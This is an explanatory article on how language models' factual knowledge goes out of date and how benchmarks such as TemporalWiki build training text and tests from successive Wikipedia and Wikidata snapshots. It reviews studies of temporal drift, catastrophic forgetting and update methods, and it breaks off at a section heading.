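# Updating Language Models Over Time and Measuring How They Go Out of Date: TemporalWiki and Its Successors

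## How language models go out of date

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numerical weights until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. The weights come to encode many of the facts in that writing, so a trained model can name the capital of Peru without looking it up. The weights stop changing when training ends, so some of the model's answers become wrong as facts change.

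On 20 July 2026, Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as British prime minister, becoming the country's seventh in a decade, according to AsiaOne's *Burnham becomes UK's 7th prime minister in decade after Starmer resigns* (2026). If a model whose training text ends in spring 2026 names Starmer as prime minister, its answer was correct until that day and then became wrong without any change to the model.

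In *Dynamic Benchmarking of Masked Language Models on Temporal Concept Drift*, Margatina, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked several versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 model that fills in blanks, for the last word of "The surname of the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is". The two standard versions named prime ministers from 2010 to 2019. These answers are hard to mark because they could have been correct when the training text was written. Three versions with extra training on tweets up to 2020, 2021 and 2022 answered correctly. Another, whose tweets stopped in 2019, gave the correct prime minister's first name, "Boris", instead of his surname.

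Developers usually publish a *knowledge cutoff* for a model, the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation for one of its large models, lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the equivalent page for a rival model, lists a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September. Burnham took office between that cutoff and the release, so the model's training text was already out of date on this point at launch.

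A cutoff is also less sharp than a single date suggests. Anthropic defines a model's "reliable" cutoff as "the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable". According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, that date is February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, although the training data run to July 2025. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* lists a cutoff of March 2026, with a warning that knowledge in some domains may stop at January 2025. This is probably partly because people keep writing about an event for years, so any training set contains relatively little about the last months it covers.

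Many systems can now search the web before answering, which adds recent text to the model's input but doesn't change its weights. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2022) argue in *TemporalWiki* that the weights still need updating, because outdated knowledge in them can conflict with the search results and lead to false statements even when the search succeeds.

### Changing language and changing facts

*Drift* is change over time, in language or in facts, that can make a fixed model perform worse. Language drifts when people coin words or give old ones new senses. Facts drift when an office changes hands or a company moves. Language and facts often drift together. Jang and colleagues give the example of the dominant coronavirus variant, which was Delta in the autumn of 2021 and Omicron near the end of that year. A model from that summer is out of date about which variant is dominant, and "Omicron"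 almost never appears in its training text as the name of a virus.

Factual change is the easier of the two to list. Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, stores each fact as a *triple* of subject, relation and object, such as (United Kingdom, head of government, Keir Starmer). When the prime minister changes, only the object changes. A *snapshot* is a complete dated copy of a source such as Wikipedia, Wikidata or a web crawl. Comparing two Wikidata snapshots produces a list of the triples that differ, and each of these can be turned into a test question. Some of the differences don't reflect events in the world, because editors also add old facts and correct mistakes.

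For running text, researchers generally use *perplexity*, the exponential of a model's average negative log-probability per token:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens) )

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that a model has old news in its weights and that each word below is one token:

- "Minister Starmer", with probabilities 0.5 and 0.125: exp((0.693 + 2.079) / 2) = 4
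- "Minister Burnham", with probabilities 0.5 and 0.005: exp((0.693 + 5.298) / 2) = 20

A perplexity of 4 corresponds to a choice among four equally likely tokens. One unexpected name has multiplied it by five. Lower is better.

*Temporal misalignment* is the gap in time between a model's training text and the data on which people test or use it. A model has *temporal robustness* to the extent that it maintains its performance on data from later dates without modification.

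### How much harm does the gap do?

Three studies from 2021 made this a research subject, and they came to rather different conclusions.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) mainly used perplexity to measure how models go out of date. Tracking one model's perplexity from month to month would have misled them, because some months have longer documents, which raise perplexity regardless of drift. They therefore trained two copies of the same 287-million-weight network on equal amounts of text. The stale copy's text ended in September 2017, while the control copy's ran through 2018 and 2019. They tested both on the same 24,000 documents from those two years and recorded the percentage by which the stale copy's perplexity exceeded the control's.

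The excess was 6% on a public news collection, 8% on abstracts of scientific papers and 16% on a much larger news collection, and it grew as the test month moved further from the end of training. The control had a bigger advantage on the larger news collection, where more than a third of its training text came from the test years, compared with about 6% on the public one. The 16% therefore isn't evidence that the larger collection drifts faster.

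Making the network larger did not slow the decline. A stale model with 60% more weights had about 5.5% lower perplexity, but it went out of date at the same rate, and by late 2019 the small up-to-date model outperformed the large stale one. Predictions of proper nouns and numbers worsened fastest, and predictions worsened more on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. Perplexity was 110 on 287 words that were new or suddenly common in the test years, such as "Novichok", compared with 22 on all words.

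Lazaridou and colleagues then ran two question-answering tests, and older training text hurt performance in only one of them. In that test, models with training text ending in successive years from 2012 to 2019 answered 438 questions about who held a given government office in 2019. They had no documents to consult, and accuracy was substantially lower for models whose text ended well before 2019. In the other test, each question came with a 2009 news article that contained the answer. A model with text to the end of 2008 extracted answers from these articles as well as one with text to the end of 2009. Both scored 0.47 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1.

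Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, looked at practical tasks. They took OpenAI's GPT-2 and finetuned it, meaning that they trained it further on examples with correct outputs attached, for eight tasks involving tweets, scientific papers, news and restaurant reviews. For each task they held the test period fixed and varied the period of the training examples. Write S(t′→t) for the score of a model with examples from period t′ on a test from period t. They defined

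D(t′→t) = −( S(t′→t) − S(t→t) ) × sign(t′ − t)

The bracket compares the model with one whose examples match the test period. The sign factor puts losses from older examples below zero and losses from newer ones above it, so both lie along one rising line. The temporal degradation score is the slope of the best-fitting line, averaged over test periods. It is roughly the number of points lost per year of misalignment.

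The rate of decline varied widely by task. F1 scores, on a scale of 100, fell by 7.72 points a year for telling Republican from Democratic politicians by their tweets, 5.46 for identifying the publisher of a news article, and 0.26 for predicting the star rating of a Yelp review. Some of the decline on the political task reflects a change in the balance of tweets between the parties more than a change in vocabulary. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed.

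Collecting new labelled examples costs money, so Luu and colleagues also tried *continual pretraining*, which is further training of an existing model on new text with its original next-word objective. This needs no labels, but it did little to keep models up to date. The model finetuned on political examples from 2015 scored 48.4 on tweets from 2020. Continual pretraining on general tweets from 2020, before the finetuning, raised this to 50.8, whereas finetuning on labelled examples from 2020 gave 78.0. Scientific abstracts showed a larger gain, but nearly all of it came from the subject matter of the added text rather than its date. Continual pretraining raised the score on a test from 2010 to 2016 from 57.2 to 66.8, and using abstracts from 1980 to 1999 still gave 66.4.

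Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, found less to worry about. They separated two effects. A fixed model may get worse over time, which they call deterioration. A model trained on newer examples may also beat an older one, even if the older one has not got worse. By their reasoning, comparing models trained on old and new examples on the same test, as Luu and colleagues did, measures only the second effect. So they also tested fixed models on successive time periods, using four tasks whose correct answers do not depend on the date. The table shows their F1 scores for RoBERTa and for a simpler network that started from random word representations, without pretraining.

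| Task and period | RoBERTa, oldest examples: first test → last test | RoBERTa, newest examples: last test | No pretraining, oldest examples: first test → last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in tweets, 2014–2019 | 67.5 → 77.8 | 80.0 | 21.8 → 10.1 |
| Restoring capital letters in news, 1987–2004 | 97.5 → 94.4 | 95.6 | 89.0 → 86.0 |
| Sentiment of product reviews, 2001–2018 | 69.9 → 73.9 | 78.9 | 41.6 → 37.7 |
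| Subject section of news articles, 1987–2004 | 84.2 → 78.2 | 86.6 | 59.7 → 48.0 |

RoBERTa got worse by a statistically significant amount on only one of the four tasks, sorting news articles by section, and it improved significantly on sentiment. Newer examples still helped on every task. The network without pretraining got worse on all four.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. First, RoBERTa's pretraining text overlaps with all the test years, so even the models trained on old examples had already seen some later language. Agarwal and Nenkova checked this with older word representations that predate the product reviews of 2016 to 2018, and the scores still rose. The second reason is harder to dismiss. Every RoBERTa model in the tweet experiment scored about ten points higher on 2019 tweets than on 2018 tweets, whatever the year of its training examples, which suggests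 that the 2019 test was easier. Luu and colleagues had kept the test fixed to avoid such differences.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. Jang and colleagues point out that the two studies of practical tasks dealt with changing language in work that needs little factual knowledge, such as classification. A review that calls a blender useless, for example, is negative in any year. But a model cannot learn who held an office in 2019 from text that ends in 2012, however well it handles language, and Agarwal and Nenkova deliberately left out such questions. Tasks that need little factual knowledge can still be affected by time, since classifying political tweets showed the largest loss of all. Luu and colleagues considered changes in language and changes in the task itself too entangled to separate.

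### Updating a model

Training a new model from scratch on newer text is expensive, and the new model starts going out of date immediately. Continual pretraining is cheaper, but it can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, a severe loss of earlier knowledge or skill. Old and new knowledge share the same weights, so an update that improves a model on new material may disturb the internal representations its older abilities depend on (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Continual Learning in Transition*). When Lazaridou and colleagues trained their outdated model for a few steps on new documents as they arrived, its perplexity on the new words fell by 40% and it went out of date more slowly, but it suffered catastrophic forgetting on older text.

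The usual terms for this tension are *stability*, keeping what the model has learned, and *plasticity*, taking in what is new. For example, an update after July 2026 should replace Starmer with Burnham but leave the capital of Peru unchanged. Improving one often worsens the other. *Replay* mixes older text into the update's training data. Hou and colleagues describe a recipe that uses a small amount of replay and raises the learning rate (the size of each training step) again. It kept losses on the original kind of text close to negligible in models of 405 million and 10 billion weights. *LoRA* freezes the existing weights and trains small added matrices whose rank sets their capacity. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, LoRA at rank 8 trains one matrix of 1,000 by 8 and another of 8 by 1,000, a total of 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

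To compare such methods for updating a model, researchers need an *adaptation benchmark*, which pairs a dated training corpus with matching tests. The standard example is TemporalWiki, which Jang and colleagues built from successive snapshots of Wikipedia and Wikidata. To find out whether a model is out of date as it stands, researchers can use an *evaluation-only benchmark*, which has a dated test set but no training text. Margatina and colleagues built one, DynamicTempLAMA, because they considered evaluation the crucial step before adaptation, since someone has to find out that a model's facts have expired before deciding to replace them.

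## How TemporalWiki turns Wikipedia edits into training text and tests

TemporalWiki followed an earlier benchmark from the same research group. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*, argued that an update should do three things: retain facts that do not change, replace facts that have expired, and acquire facts that are new. They named this task Continual Knowledge Learning and wrote a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences for each aim:

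- **InvariantLAMA** has 17,474 sentences about facts that should stay the same, such as the maker of the iPod Touch (Apple).
- **UpdatedLAMA** has 924 sentences for which older and newer texts give conflicting answers. One asks for the prime minister of England, with Theresa May as the old answer and Boris Johnson as the new one.
- **NewLAMA** has 797 sentences whose answers appear only in the newer text, such as the sum that Tesla invested in bitcoin ($1.5 billion).

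The model was T5, which has 737 million weights and had been trained on a web crawl from April 2019 and a Wikipedia snapshot from May 2020. To update it, Jang and colleagues collected 221,779 news articles published between May 2020 and April 2021. The articles contained about 168 million tokens, roughly 1/750 of the number in the web crawl.

To compare updating methods, they defined a ratio of forgetting to learning. For a single update it is

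FUAR = F / (U + A)

F is the number of percentage points the model loses on InvariantLAMA, U is the number it gains on UpdatedLAMA, and A is the number it gains on NewLAMA. Negative values count as zero. A FUAR of 0 means the model forgot nothing, and a FUAR of 1 means it lost as many points as it gained.

Ordinary continual pretraining on the news articles scored 1.08, because the model's accuracy on InvariantLAMA fell 11.28 points, from 24.17% to 12.89%, while its two gains added up to about 10.4 points. LoRA did better, at 0.55. The best method, at 0.28, froze T5's encoder, the part that processes the input. It added a second, smaller encoder and trained it together with the original decoder, the part that produces the answer. Replay was the worst, at 1.74. Compared with ordinary continual pretraining, its accuracy was only about one point higher on the old facts, and it was lower on UpdatedLAMA,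 at 6.49% instead of 10.17%.

FUAR can rank methods evaluated on the same tests, but it does not compare numbers of facts, because the tests differ so much in size. A loss of 11.28 points on InvariantLAMA is about 1,970 sentences, whereas the gain of 8.55 points on UpdatedLAMA is 79 sentences. Jang and colleagues therefore read FUAR too literally when they interpret a value of 1 as one old fact forgotten for each fact gained.

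A model that has to stay current needs many updates, and the same study found that splitting an update makes forgetting worse. Jang and colleagues trained T5 on a tenth of the news articles, either all at once or in two batches ordered by date, using the same number of training steps. Accuracy on InvariantLAMA was 11.86% after one update and 9.40% after two.

The benchmark could not test further updates to a model, because its news stopped in April 2021. Johnson left office in 2022, but UpdatedLAMA still lists him as the current answer. Extending the benchmark would have taken a lot of manual work. For each sentence in UpdatedLAMA and NewLAMA, a crowd worker chose a question about recent events from a computer-generated list and turned it into a sentence with a blank. One of 11 hired experts then searched the old web crawl to check whether it contained a different answer, the same answer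 or no answer.

TemporalWiki produces training text and tests without human annotators. Wikipedia and Wikidata both publish new snapshots every month, so Jang and colleagues wrote one procedure to extract training text from a pair of Wikipedia snapshots and another to extract tests from the matching pair of Wikidata snapshots.

### The training text: TWiki-Diffsets

A *TWiki-Diffset* contains the text that is new or different in the later of two consecutive Wikipedia snapshots. The procedure goes through every article in the later snapshot and looks for an article with the same identification number in the earlier one. If there is none, the whole article goes into the training text. If there is one, the procedure compares the two versions paragraph by paragraph:

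- If no sentence of a paragraph matches the old article, it keeps the whole paragraph.
- If some sentences match and others do not, it keeps only the ones that differ.
- If every sentence matches, it keeps nothing.

An earlier version of the Wikipedia article on LifeBank, a Philippine lender, listed 520 branches as of September 2021. By the December snapshot, an editor had changed this to 536 branches as of December 2021 and added the numbers of district and zonal offices. The article has the same identification number in the November and December snapshots, so the procedure compares its paragraphs, finds the altered sentence and copies the new version into the training text. It does not copy the old figure, so nothing in the training text shows that 536 replaced 520. The article on the Omicron variant of the coronavirus was not in the November snapshot, so the procedure copies all of it.

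TemporalWiki's update for August to September 2021 contains 347 million tokens from about 306,000 articles. It is about one-thirteenth the size of the full September snapshot, which has 4.6 billion tokens in 6.3 million articles. The next two monthly updates are each almost the same size as the first, and the last, for November to December, has 376 million tokens.

Much of this text is probably not new information. The comparison works like git diff, a programming tool that lists the lines that differ between two versions of a file, and it cannot distinguish a new fact from better phrasing. *DocMEdit* (2025), a later dataset made from Wikipedia snapshots, cites earlier research showing that most Wikipedia edits concern style, and it discards any edit that does not add at least one named entity. The sizes of the Diffsets also suggest that much of the text is old. The August to September text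 averages about 1,130 tokens per contributing article, compared with about 730 for a complete Wikipedia article. Editors may simply work more on long articles, but a light revision of a long paragraph can also bring a lot of old information back into the training text.

This matters less for training than it would for testing. Training a model on a reworded old fact does little harm and may help it remember the fact, though it makes the update larger than necessary. Researchers have kept using the technique. *When to Review* (2026), a study of how to schedule the repetition of old text, takes its training text from sentences that differ between Wikipedia snapshots of November 2023 and January 2024. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark about outdated search results, starts with a similar comparison, then uses language models to screen the changed sentences and keep only factual changes.

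### The tests: TWiki-Probes

A *TWiki-Probe* is the set of test facts for the same month. It is divided into Changed facts, which measure plasticity, and Unchanged facts, which measure stability. Continual Knowledge Learning had separated replaced facts from new ones, but TemporalWiki puts both under Changed.

The procedure takes each triple in the later Wikidata snapshot and checks it against the earlier snapshot:

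1. If the earlier snapshot has no triple with this subject, the triple is Changed.
2. If it has the subject but not with this relation, the triple is Changed.
3. If it has the same subject, relation and object, the triple is Unchanged.
4. If it has the subject and relation, but only with other objects, the triple is Changed.

Carlo Alighiero died in Rome on 11 September 2021, and the October snapshot of Wikidata contains the triple (Carlo Alighiero, place of death, Rome). Assuming the September snapshot had an entry for him but no place of death, the triple is Changed under rule 2. The basketball player Mario Chalmers signed with the Indios de Mayagüez on 27 September. Wikidata already listed other teams for him, so the triple for his new team is Changed under rule 4. A triple that appears in both snapshots, such as (Barack Obama, born in, Hawaii), is Unchanged under rule 3.

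This sorting alone would give an unfair test, because people edit Wikipedia and Wikidata separately. A triple may be new in Wikidata in a month when nobody edited the matching Wikipedia article, so a model could not learn it from that month's update. Jang and colleagues therefore match each Wikipedia article to its Wikidata entry. They then keep a Changed triple only if its subject has an article in that month's Diffset, and an Unchanged triple only if its subject has an article anywhere in Wikipedia. Finally, they require the object to appear in the article's text. Alighiero's triple passes because the new text on him states that he died in Rome.

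The last requirement checks only that a name appears in the new text, not that the text states the relation. If the text had mentioned Rome only as a city where Alighiero once worked, the fact about his place of death would still have passed.

Three filters follow the alignment:

- **Overlap.** They remove a triple if its subject contains its object or the reverse. A question about where the University of Glasgow is located, for example, gives away its own answer.
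- **Length.** They remove a triple if its object has more than five words.
- **Repetition.** They limit any one subject to 1% of the set, and any one relation or object to 5%. Otherwise a few common kinds of fact could dominate the result.

The table follows the comparison of August with September 2021 through these steps.

| Stage | Changed triples | Unchanged triples |
|---|---|---|
| After sorting | 1,209,272 | 514,017 |
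| After alignment | 2,329 | 10,133 |
| After the three filters | 1,776 | 6,935 |

Alignment removes 99.8% of the Changed triples, and the filters then remove about a quarter of the rest, so the final test contains roughly one in 680 of the original changes. This loss matters less than its size suggests, because much of Wikidata concerns things that few people would ask a language model about. *WiDiff* (Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues, 2026) extracted the database's complete edit history up to June 2025. Of its 121 million entities, 45 million were scholarly articles and 8 million were astronomical objects. About nine in ten changes to the values in these entries created a new statement, mostly through automated imports. Few such entries are likely to have a Wikipedia article, let alone one edited in the right month. The remaining test facts therefore lean towards subjects that were prominent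 or in the news.

A Wikidata snapshot contains about 2.8 billion facts, nearly all of them the same as a month before. Jang and colleagues mention in a footnote that they therefore took a random 0.1% of the triples after sorting them into Changed and Unchanged. This makes sense only if they sampled the Unchanged triples alone. If they had sampled both groups, the full database would have had more than twice as many changed facts as unchanged ones, which contradicts their reason for sampling. On this reading, the 514,017 Unchanged triples represent about 514 million, and around 0.2% of the sorted facts changed during the month. But 514 million is still well short of 2.8 billion, so the figures do not fully agree. The four-to-one ratio of Unchanged to Changed facts in the finished test results from sampling and filtering, so it does not show how fast the world changes.

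Each of the other three months yielded between 1,358 and 1,982 Changed facts and about 7,300 Unchanged ones. Jang and colleagues released data for only the five snapshots from August to December 2021, so the data have aged just as the predecessor's news articles did. Unlike with the predecessor, though, anyone can run the accompanying code on later snapshots.

### A changed entry is not always a changed world

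TemporalWiki counts a triple as "changed" if it appears in the later snapshot but not in the earlier one. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that such a change need not reflect an event in the world. The four examples they give from the September to October test show the range of cases the label covers.

Alighiero's death and Chalmers's new contract are changes in the world, both dated to September 2021. The third example is (Shang-Chi and the Legend of the Ten Rings, instance of, film). The film was new that year, but it did not become a film in September. The last is (Out of Shadows, language of work or name, Spanish). In the matching Wikipedia sentence, the book "was later translated into Portuguese, Turkish and Spanish", with no date given. The translation may have come out years before an editor recorded it, in which case only the database changed in September.

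Database researchers separate these cases by giving each fact two dates. *Valid time* is when the fact became true in the world, and *transaction time* is when somebody entered it in the database. The two are at most a few weeks apart for Alighiero's death but may be decades apart for a late entry. TemporalWiki sorts facts by transaction time, but whether a model is out of date depends on valid time.

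Late entries are common. In *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?*, Shrinivasan and Razniewski (2022) examined the 27 changes that Wikidata recorded in 2018 across 42 properties of the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo. Only two reflected real-world changes, including his move to Juventus. Ten were late additions, such as his father's name, and 15 were corrections, such as changing his height from 185 cm to 185.4 cm.

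They then took 2,533 Premier League footballers and manually checked a random sample of 50 changes from 2020 for each of four properties. Overall, 9% of the changes reflected real events, 62% were late additions and 29% were corrections. The share of real events was 17% for a player's team, 15% for awards, 2% for competitions played in and zero for the country represented.

These percentages do not apply directly to TemporalWiki. They concern footballers, and the sample gave equal weight to four properties that may not change equally often. TemporalWiki's alignment probably raises the share of real events, because it requires that the subject's Wikipedia article gained new text in the same month. But it does not exclude late additions. An editor who expands a neglected article may well complete its Wikidata entry in the same week, and both edits would then look like recent events. The published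 counts do not show how many of the 1,776 Changed facts reflected recent events.

A late addition is a weak question for a test of updating, because a model that read about the Spanish translation in its original training text can answer correctly without learning anything from the update. Comparing the model's scores before and after the update reduces this problem, since a fact it already knew adds little to the improvement. Late additions are worse for a test of drift, because a model that fails on one may never have known the fact, so the failure does not show that its knowledge has gone out of date.

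The Unchanged label can also mislead. Wikidata often keeps a fact after it has ended and marks it with an end date, or gives the current fact a higher rank. Cortés and colleagues explain that this lets the database hold past facts as well as current ones. TemporalWiki's published sorting procedure compares only subjects, relations and objects, and doesn't check dates or ranks. If a snapshot lists both Keir Starmer, with an end date, and Andy Burnham as head of the British government, the procedure labels the Burnham fact Changed and the Starmer fact Unchanged. A model would then score better on stability if it still linked the office with Starmer. This is harmless for some other relations, such as team membership, because it remains true that a player once belonged to a team.

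Two later datasets deal with these problems in different ways. For *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) compared Wikidata snapshots from April 2021 and April 2023 and found that most differences came from reorganisation of the database. The *Encyclopédie*, for example, had changed from an instance of "encyclopedia" to an instance of "written work". They therefore selected by hand six relations, such as head of government, in which a difference most likely reflects a real change. This gives clean questions, but nearly all of them are about who holds a position.

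In *WikiFactDiff*, Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2024) kept a much wider range of relations and used the dates. They compared snapshots from January 2021 and February 2023, and sorted facts into new, obsolete and static. Ronaldo's membership of the Portuguese national team is static, his place at Juventus is obsolete and his place at Al-Nassr is new. Under TemporalWiki's rules, the Juventus fact would count as Unchanged for as long as its triple stayed in the database. If the nature of a change was unclear, they discarded all facts with that subject and relation.

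Dates are only a partial solution, because most Wikidata facts have none. Shrinivasan and Razniewski found at least one dated team for 99% of their footballers, but the next best-covered property, the number of matches played, had a date for only 3.9%. WikiFactDiff has the same problem. Of its 327,688 updates, 155,105 add a relation to an existing subject, and Ammar Khodja and colleagues warn that some of these facts may simply have been missing from Wikidata before. Only 32,875 updates, about a tenth, replace one object with another.

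### What the procedures leave out

Both TemporalWiki procedures start from the contents of the later snapshot and compare them with the earlier one, so they miss anything that was deleted. The Diffset does not record that a false sentence was deleted, and the Probe has no question about a removed triple. Jang and colleagues list this as a limitation to address in future work, noting that volunteers often delete material because it is wrong. A model that learned such an error from the August snapshot may keep it through every later update, and the Probe will not detect it.

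A fact can also stop being true without a new one replacing it, as when a player leaves a team and does not join another. Wikipedia may report the departure in a new sentence, which then enters the training text, but TemporalWiki does not test whether the model still gives the old fact as true. WikiFactDiff contains 2,798 updates of this kind, under 1% of its total. Cortés and colleagues record deletions as separate changes, with a date and the editor's comment, so data for building such tests now exists.

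The tests also cover much less than the training text. The number of LifeBank branches, 536, is in the Diffset, but it can become a test question only if somebody has also entered it in Wikidata. Facts that do not fit a triple, such as the reason for a resignation or the course of a war, cannot become test questions.

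## What the TemporalWiki experiments found

Jang and colleagues tested the benchmark on GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million weights. To bring it up to date, they first trained it on the complete August 2021 snapshot of Wikipedia, in four passes. They call the result Initial, and every experiment starts from it. They then updated the model month by month from September to December 2021, measuring its perplexity after each update on that month's Changed and Unchanged facts.

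TemporalWiki compares seven conditions. Initial is the original model with no further training. Full trains on the month's entire Wikipedia snapshot, while Diff trains only on the much smaller Diffset. Both use ordinary continual pretraining and go through the text once. The other four, RecAdam, Mix-review, LoRA and K-Adapter, also train on the Diffsets but use methods intended to limit forgetting.

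### Four ways to limit forgetting

**RecAdam** penalises the model for moving its weights away from their starting values. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Recall and Learn*, defined its training loss at step t as

Loss = λ(t) × (loss on new data) + (1 − λ(t)) × ½γ × Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its starting value and γ sets the strength of the penalty. λ(t) rises from near 0 to near 1 during training, so the penalty dominates at first and then fades. This suited Chen and colleagues, who cared only about performance on the new task. In their experiments, λ(t) reached its halfway point after 1,000 steps at most. Jang and colleagues kept the same settings, but their updates lasted about 12,000 steps, so RecAdam was probably equivalent to ordinary training for most of each update.

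**Mix-review** is a form of replay. *Analyzing the Forgetting Problem in Pretrain-Finetuning of Open-domain Dialogue Response Models* (He, Liu and Cho, 2019) introduced it for chatbots that lost general knowledge when trained on conversations. With 100,000 new utterances and a mix ratio of 4, it adds 400,000 randomly chosen old ones in the first pass. A decay factor of 0.9 reduces this to 360,000 in the second pass. TemporalWiki uses a ratio of 2 and takes the old text from the August snapshot, so about two-thirds of the text in each update is old.

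**LoRA** adds its small trainable matrices to every layer of the model.

**K-Adapter** freezes the original weights, as LoRA does, but trains a separate, smaller network alongside the model. This network receives the outputs of some of the model's intermediate layers, and its output is joined to the model's. In *K-Adapter*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2020) gave each kind of knowledge its own adapter, so that training one could not disturb another. Jang and colleagues instead added 103 million weights once and trained those same weights in all four updates. The December update can therefore overwrite what the adapter learned in September, though it can't change the original weights.

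### Results on changed and unchanged facts

Each cell in the table gives perplexity on changed facts, then on unchanged facts. Lower perplexity is better. The times are for one update on eight V100 GPUs.

| Condition | Hours per update | September | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0 | 365 / 386 | 416 / 357 | 421 / 351 | 452 / 357 |
| Full | 24 | 360 / 379 | 437 / 389 | 383 / 337 | 435 / 381 |
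| Diff | 2.5 | 284 / 409 | 337 / 410 | 368 / 465 | 365 / 392 |
| RecAdam | 4 | 253 / 358 | 307 / 376 | 338 / 439 | 357 / 401 |
| Mix-review | 6 | 275 / 338 | 381 / 394 | 370 / 376 | 323 / 314 |
| LoRA | 2 | 333 / 387 | 371 / 360 | 392 / 382 | 408 / 361 |
| K-Adapter | 2 | 297 / 340 | 338 / 327 | 333 / 325 | 375 / 334 |

The first update shows the expected trade-off between plasticity and stability. Diff lowered perplexity on changed facts from 364.82 to 284.34 but raised it on unchanged facts from 386.16 to 409.31. Full took almost ten times as long and barely changed either perplexity.

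In every month, all five conditions that used the Diffsets did better on changed facts than Initial, the model that was never updated. Full did worse than Initial in October, with a perplexity of 437 compared with 416.

Jang and colleagues average the two perplexities to give stability and plasticity equal weight. On this average they describe K-Adapter as the most robust method, but it was the best in only two months:

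- **September:** RecAdam, at 305.59, just ahead of Mix-review at 306.25
- **October:** K-Adapter, at 332.35
- **November:** K-Adapter, at 328.86
- **December:** Mix-review, at 318.72, well ahead of K-Adapter at 354.10

It is still fair to call K-Adapter "robust", because it was the only method with lower perplexity than Initial on both kinds of fact in all four months. It also took a twelfth of Full's training time. The paper's conclusion applies that twelvefold reduction to training on Diffsets in general, but measured in hours, it holds only for K-Adapter and LoRA. Mix-review was only four times faster than Full because it adds so much old text.

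The table also does not match Jang and colleagues' claim that all four methods "surpass or are on par with" Diff on changed facts, so that protecting old knowledge does not come at the expense of new knowledge. RecAdam beat Diff every month, and K-Adapter was worse in three months by 5% or less, which could count as a tie. But Mix-review was 13% worse in October, and LoRA was worse in all four months, by 7% to 17%, so for LoRA at least, protecting old knowledge made the model learn less.

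Small differences in this table may be noise, because it has only one number for each condition and month, with no error ranges. Full's results give a rough idea of how large the noise is. Full trained every month on nearly all of the unchanged text, so it should have forgotten little. Yet its perplexity on unchanged facts was 2% below Initial's in September, 9% above it in October, 4% below in November and 7% above in December.

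### Does forgetting build up?

Each month's test contains different facts, so the numbers in a row of the table do not form a trend. Initial's perplexity on changed facts rises from 365 to 452 although its weights never change. Some of this increase may be drift, because the later facts are further from August 2021, but they may also just be harder to predict.

This affects the claim that Diff gets consistently worse on unchanged facts as updates accumulate. Its perplexities were 409, 410, 465 and 392, so its best result came after the last update. Comparing Diff with Initial on the same month's test controls for differences between the monthly tests. The gap between them grows for three months and then shrinks (third row of the next table).

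Jang and colleagues also ran the tests after *light-tuning*, a brief round of training that shows the model the test's format. They trained for one pass over 500 Wikidata facts that are not in the test, using a low learning rate. The table shows how far Diff's perplexity was above or below Initial's, with and without light-tuning.

| Diff compared with Initial | September | October | November | December |
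|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed facts, no light-tuning | −22% | −19% | −13% | −19% |
| Changed facts, light-tuned | −18% | −15% | −9% | −7% |
| Unchanged facts, no light-tuning | +6% | +15% | +33% | +10% |
| Unchanged facts, light-tuned | +3% | +16% | +25% | +26% |

With light-tuning, the loss on unchanged facts grew every month and the gain on changed facts shrank. Diff had the best average of all seven conditions in September and October. By November its average was worse than Initial's, 144.7 compared with 139.2, so on this measure not updating the model would have been better. Full also had a better average than Diff in November and December.

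The light-tuned results therefore support more strongly than the main results the claim that forgetting accumulates. They also weaken the claim that training on Diffsets beats training on full snapshots, which held in three of the four months without light-tuning. Jang and colleagues prefer the results without light-tuning because the light-tuned results depend heavily on which 500 facts are sampled.

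TemporalWiki also tested the models on ordinary text, using 10,000 passages from each month's Diffset and 10,000 from the rest of Wikipedia. It measured perplexity on proper nouns only, as a stand-in for factual knowledge. On the rest of Wikipedia, Diff's perplexity rose quickly relative to Initial's, while Full's stayed level. All four protective methods slowed the rise, Mix-review most of all. On the Diffset passages, Diff did much better than Full, which was barely better than Initial. Both Diff and Full had trained on these passages, so low perplexity there may partly reflect memorised wording. Memorisation is less of a concern for the rising perplexity on the rest of Wikipedia, which is good evidence that ordinary updates erode older knowledge.

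### Testing each update on every month's facts

For the main results, Jang and colleagues tested each model only on facts from the month of its latest update. They also tested the Full, Diff and K-Adapter models from each month on the changed facts of the other months. The results form a grid for each method, with the month of the latest update on one axis and the month of the tested facts on the other.

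The September, November and December models were all tested on the November facts. The November model had just been trained on text about them. The September model had not, so its result shows how well an outdated model handles later facts. The December model had been updated once more, so its result shows whether that update erased what the model had learned in November. Because the test is the same for all three, this comparison is fairer than one between months in the main table.

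Diff and K-Adapter generally did best when the two months matched. When the months did not match, K-Adapter's perplexity rose less than Diff's, so it was less sensitive to temporal misalignment in either direction. Full's results depended mostly on how many updates it had received, and hardly at all on whether the months matched. Jang and colleagues suggest that this is because each new snapshot repeats facts that Full has already trained on. This could explain why Full improves on older facts, but not why more training would help with facts that no snapshot yet contains.

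### Perplexity and correct answers

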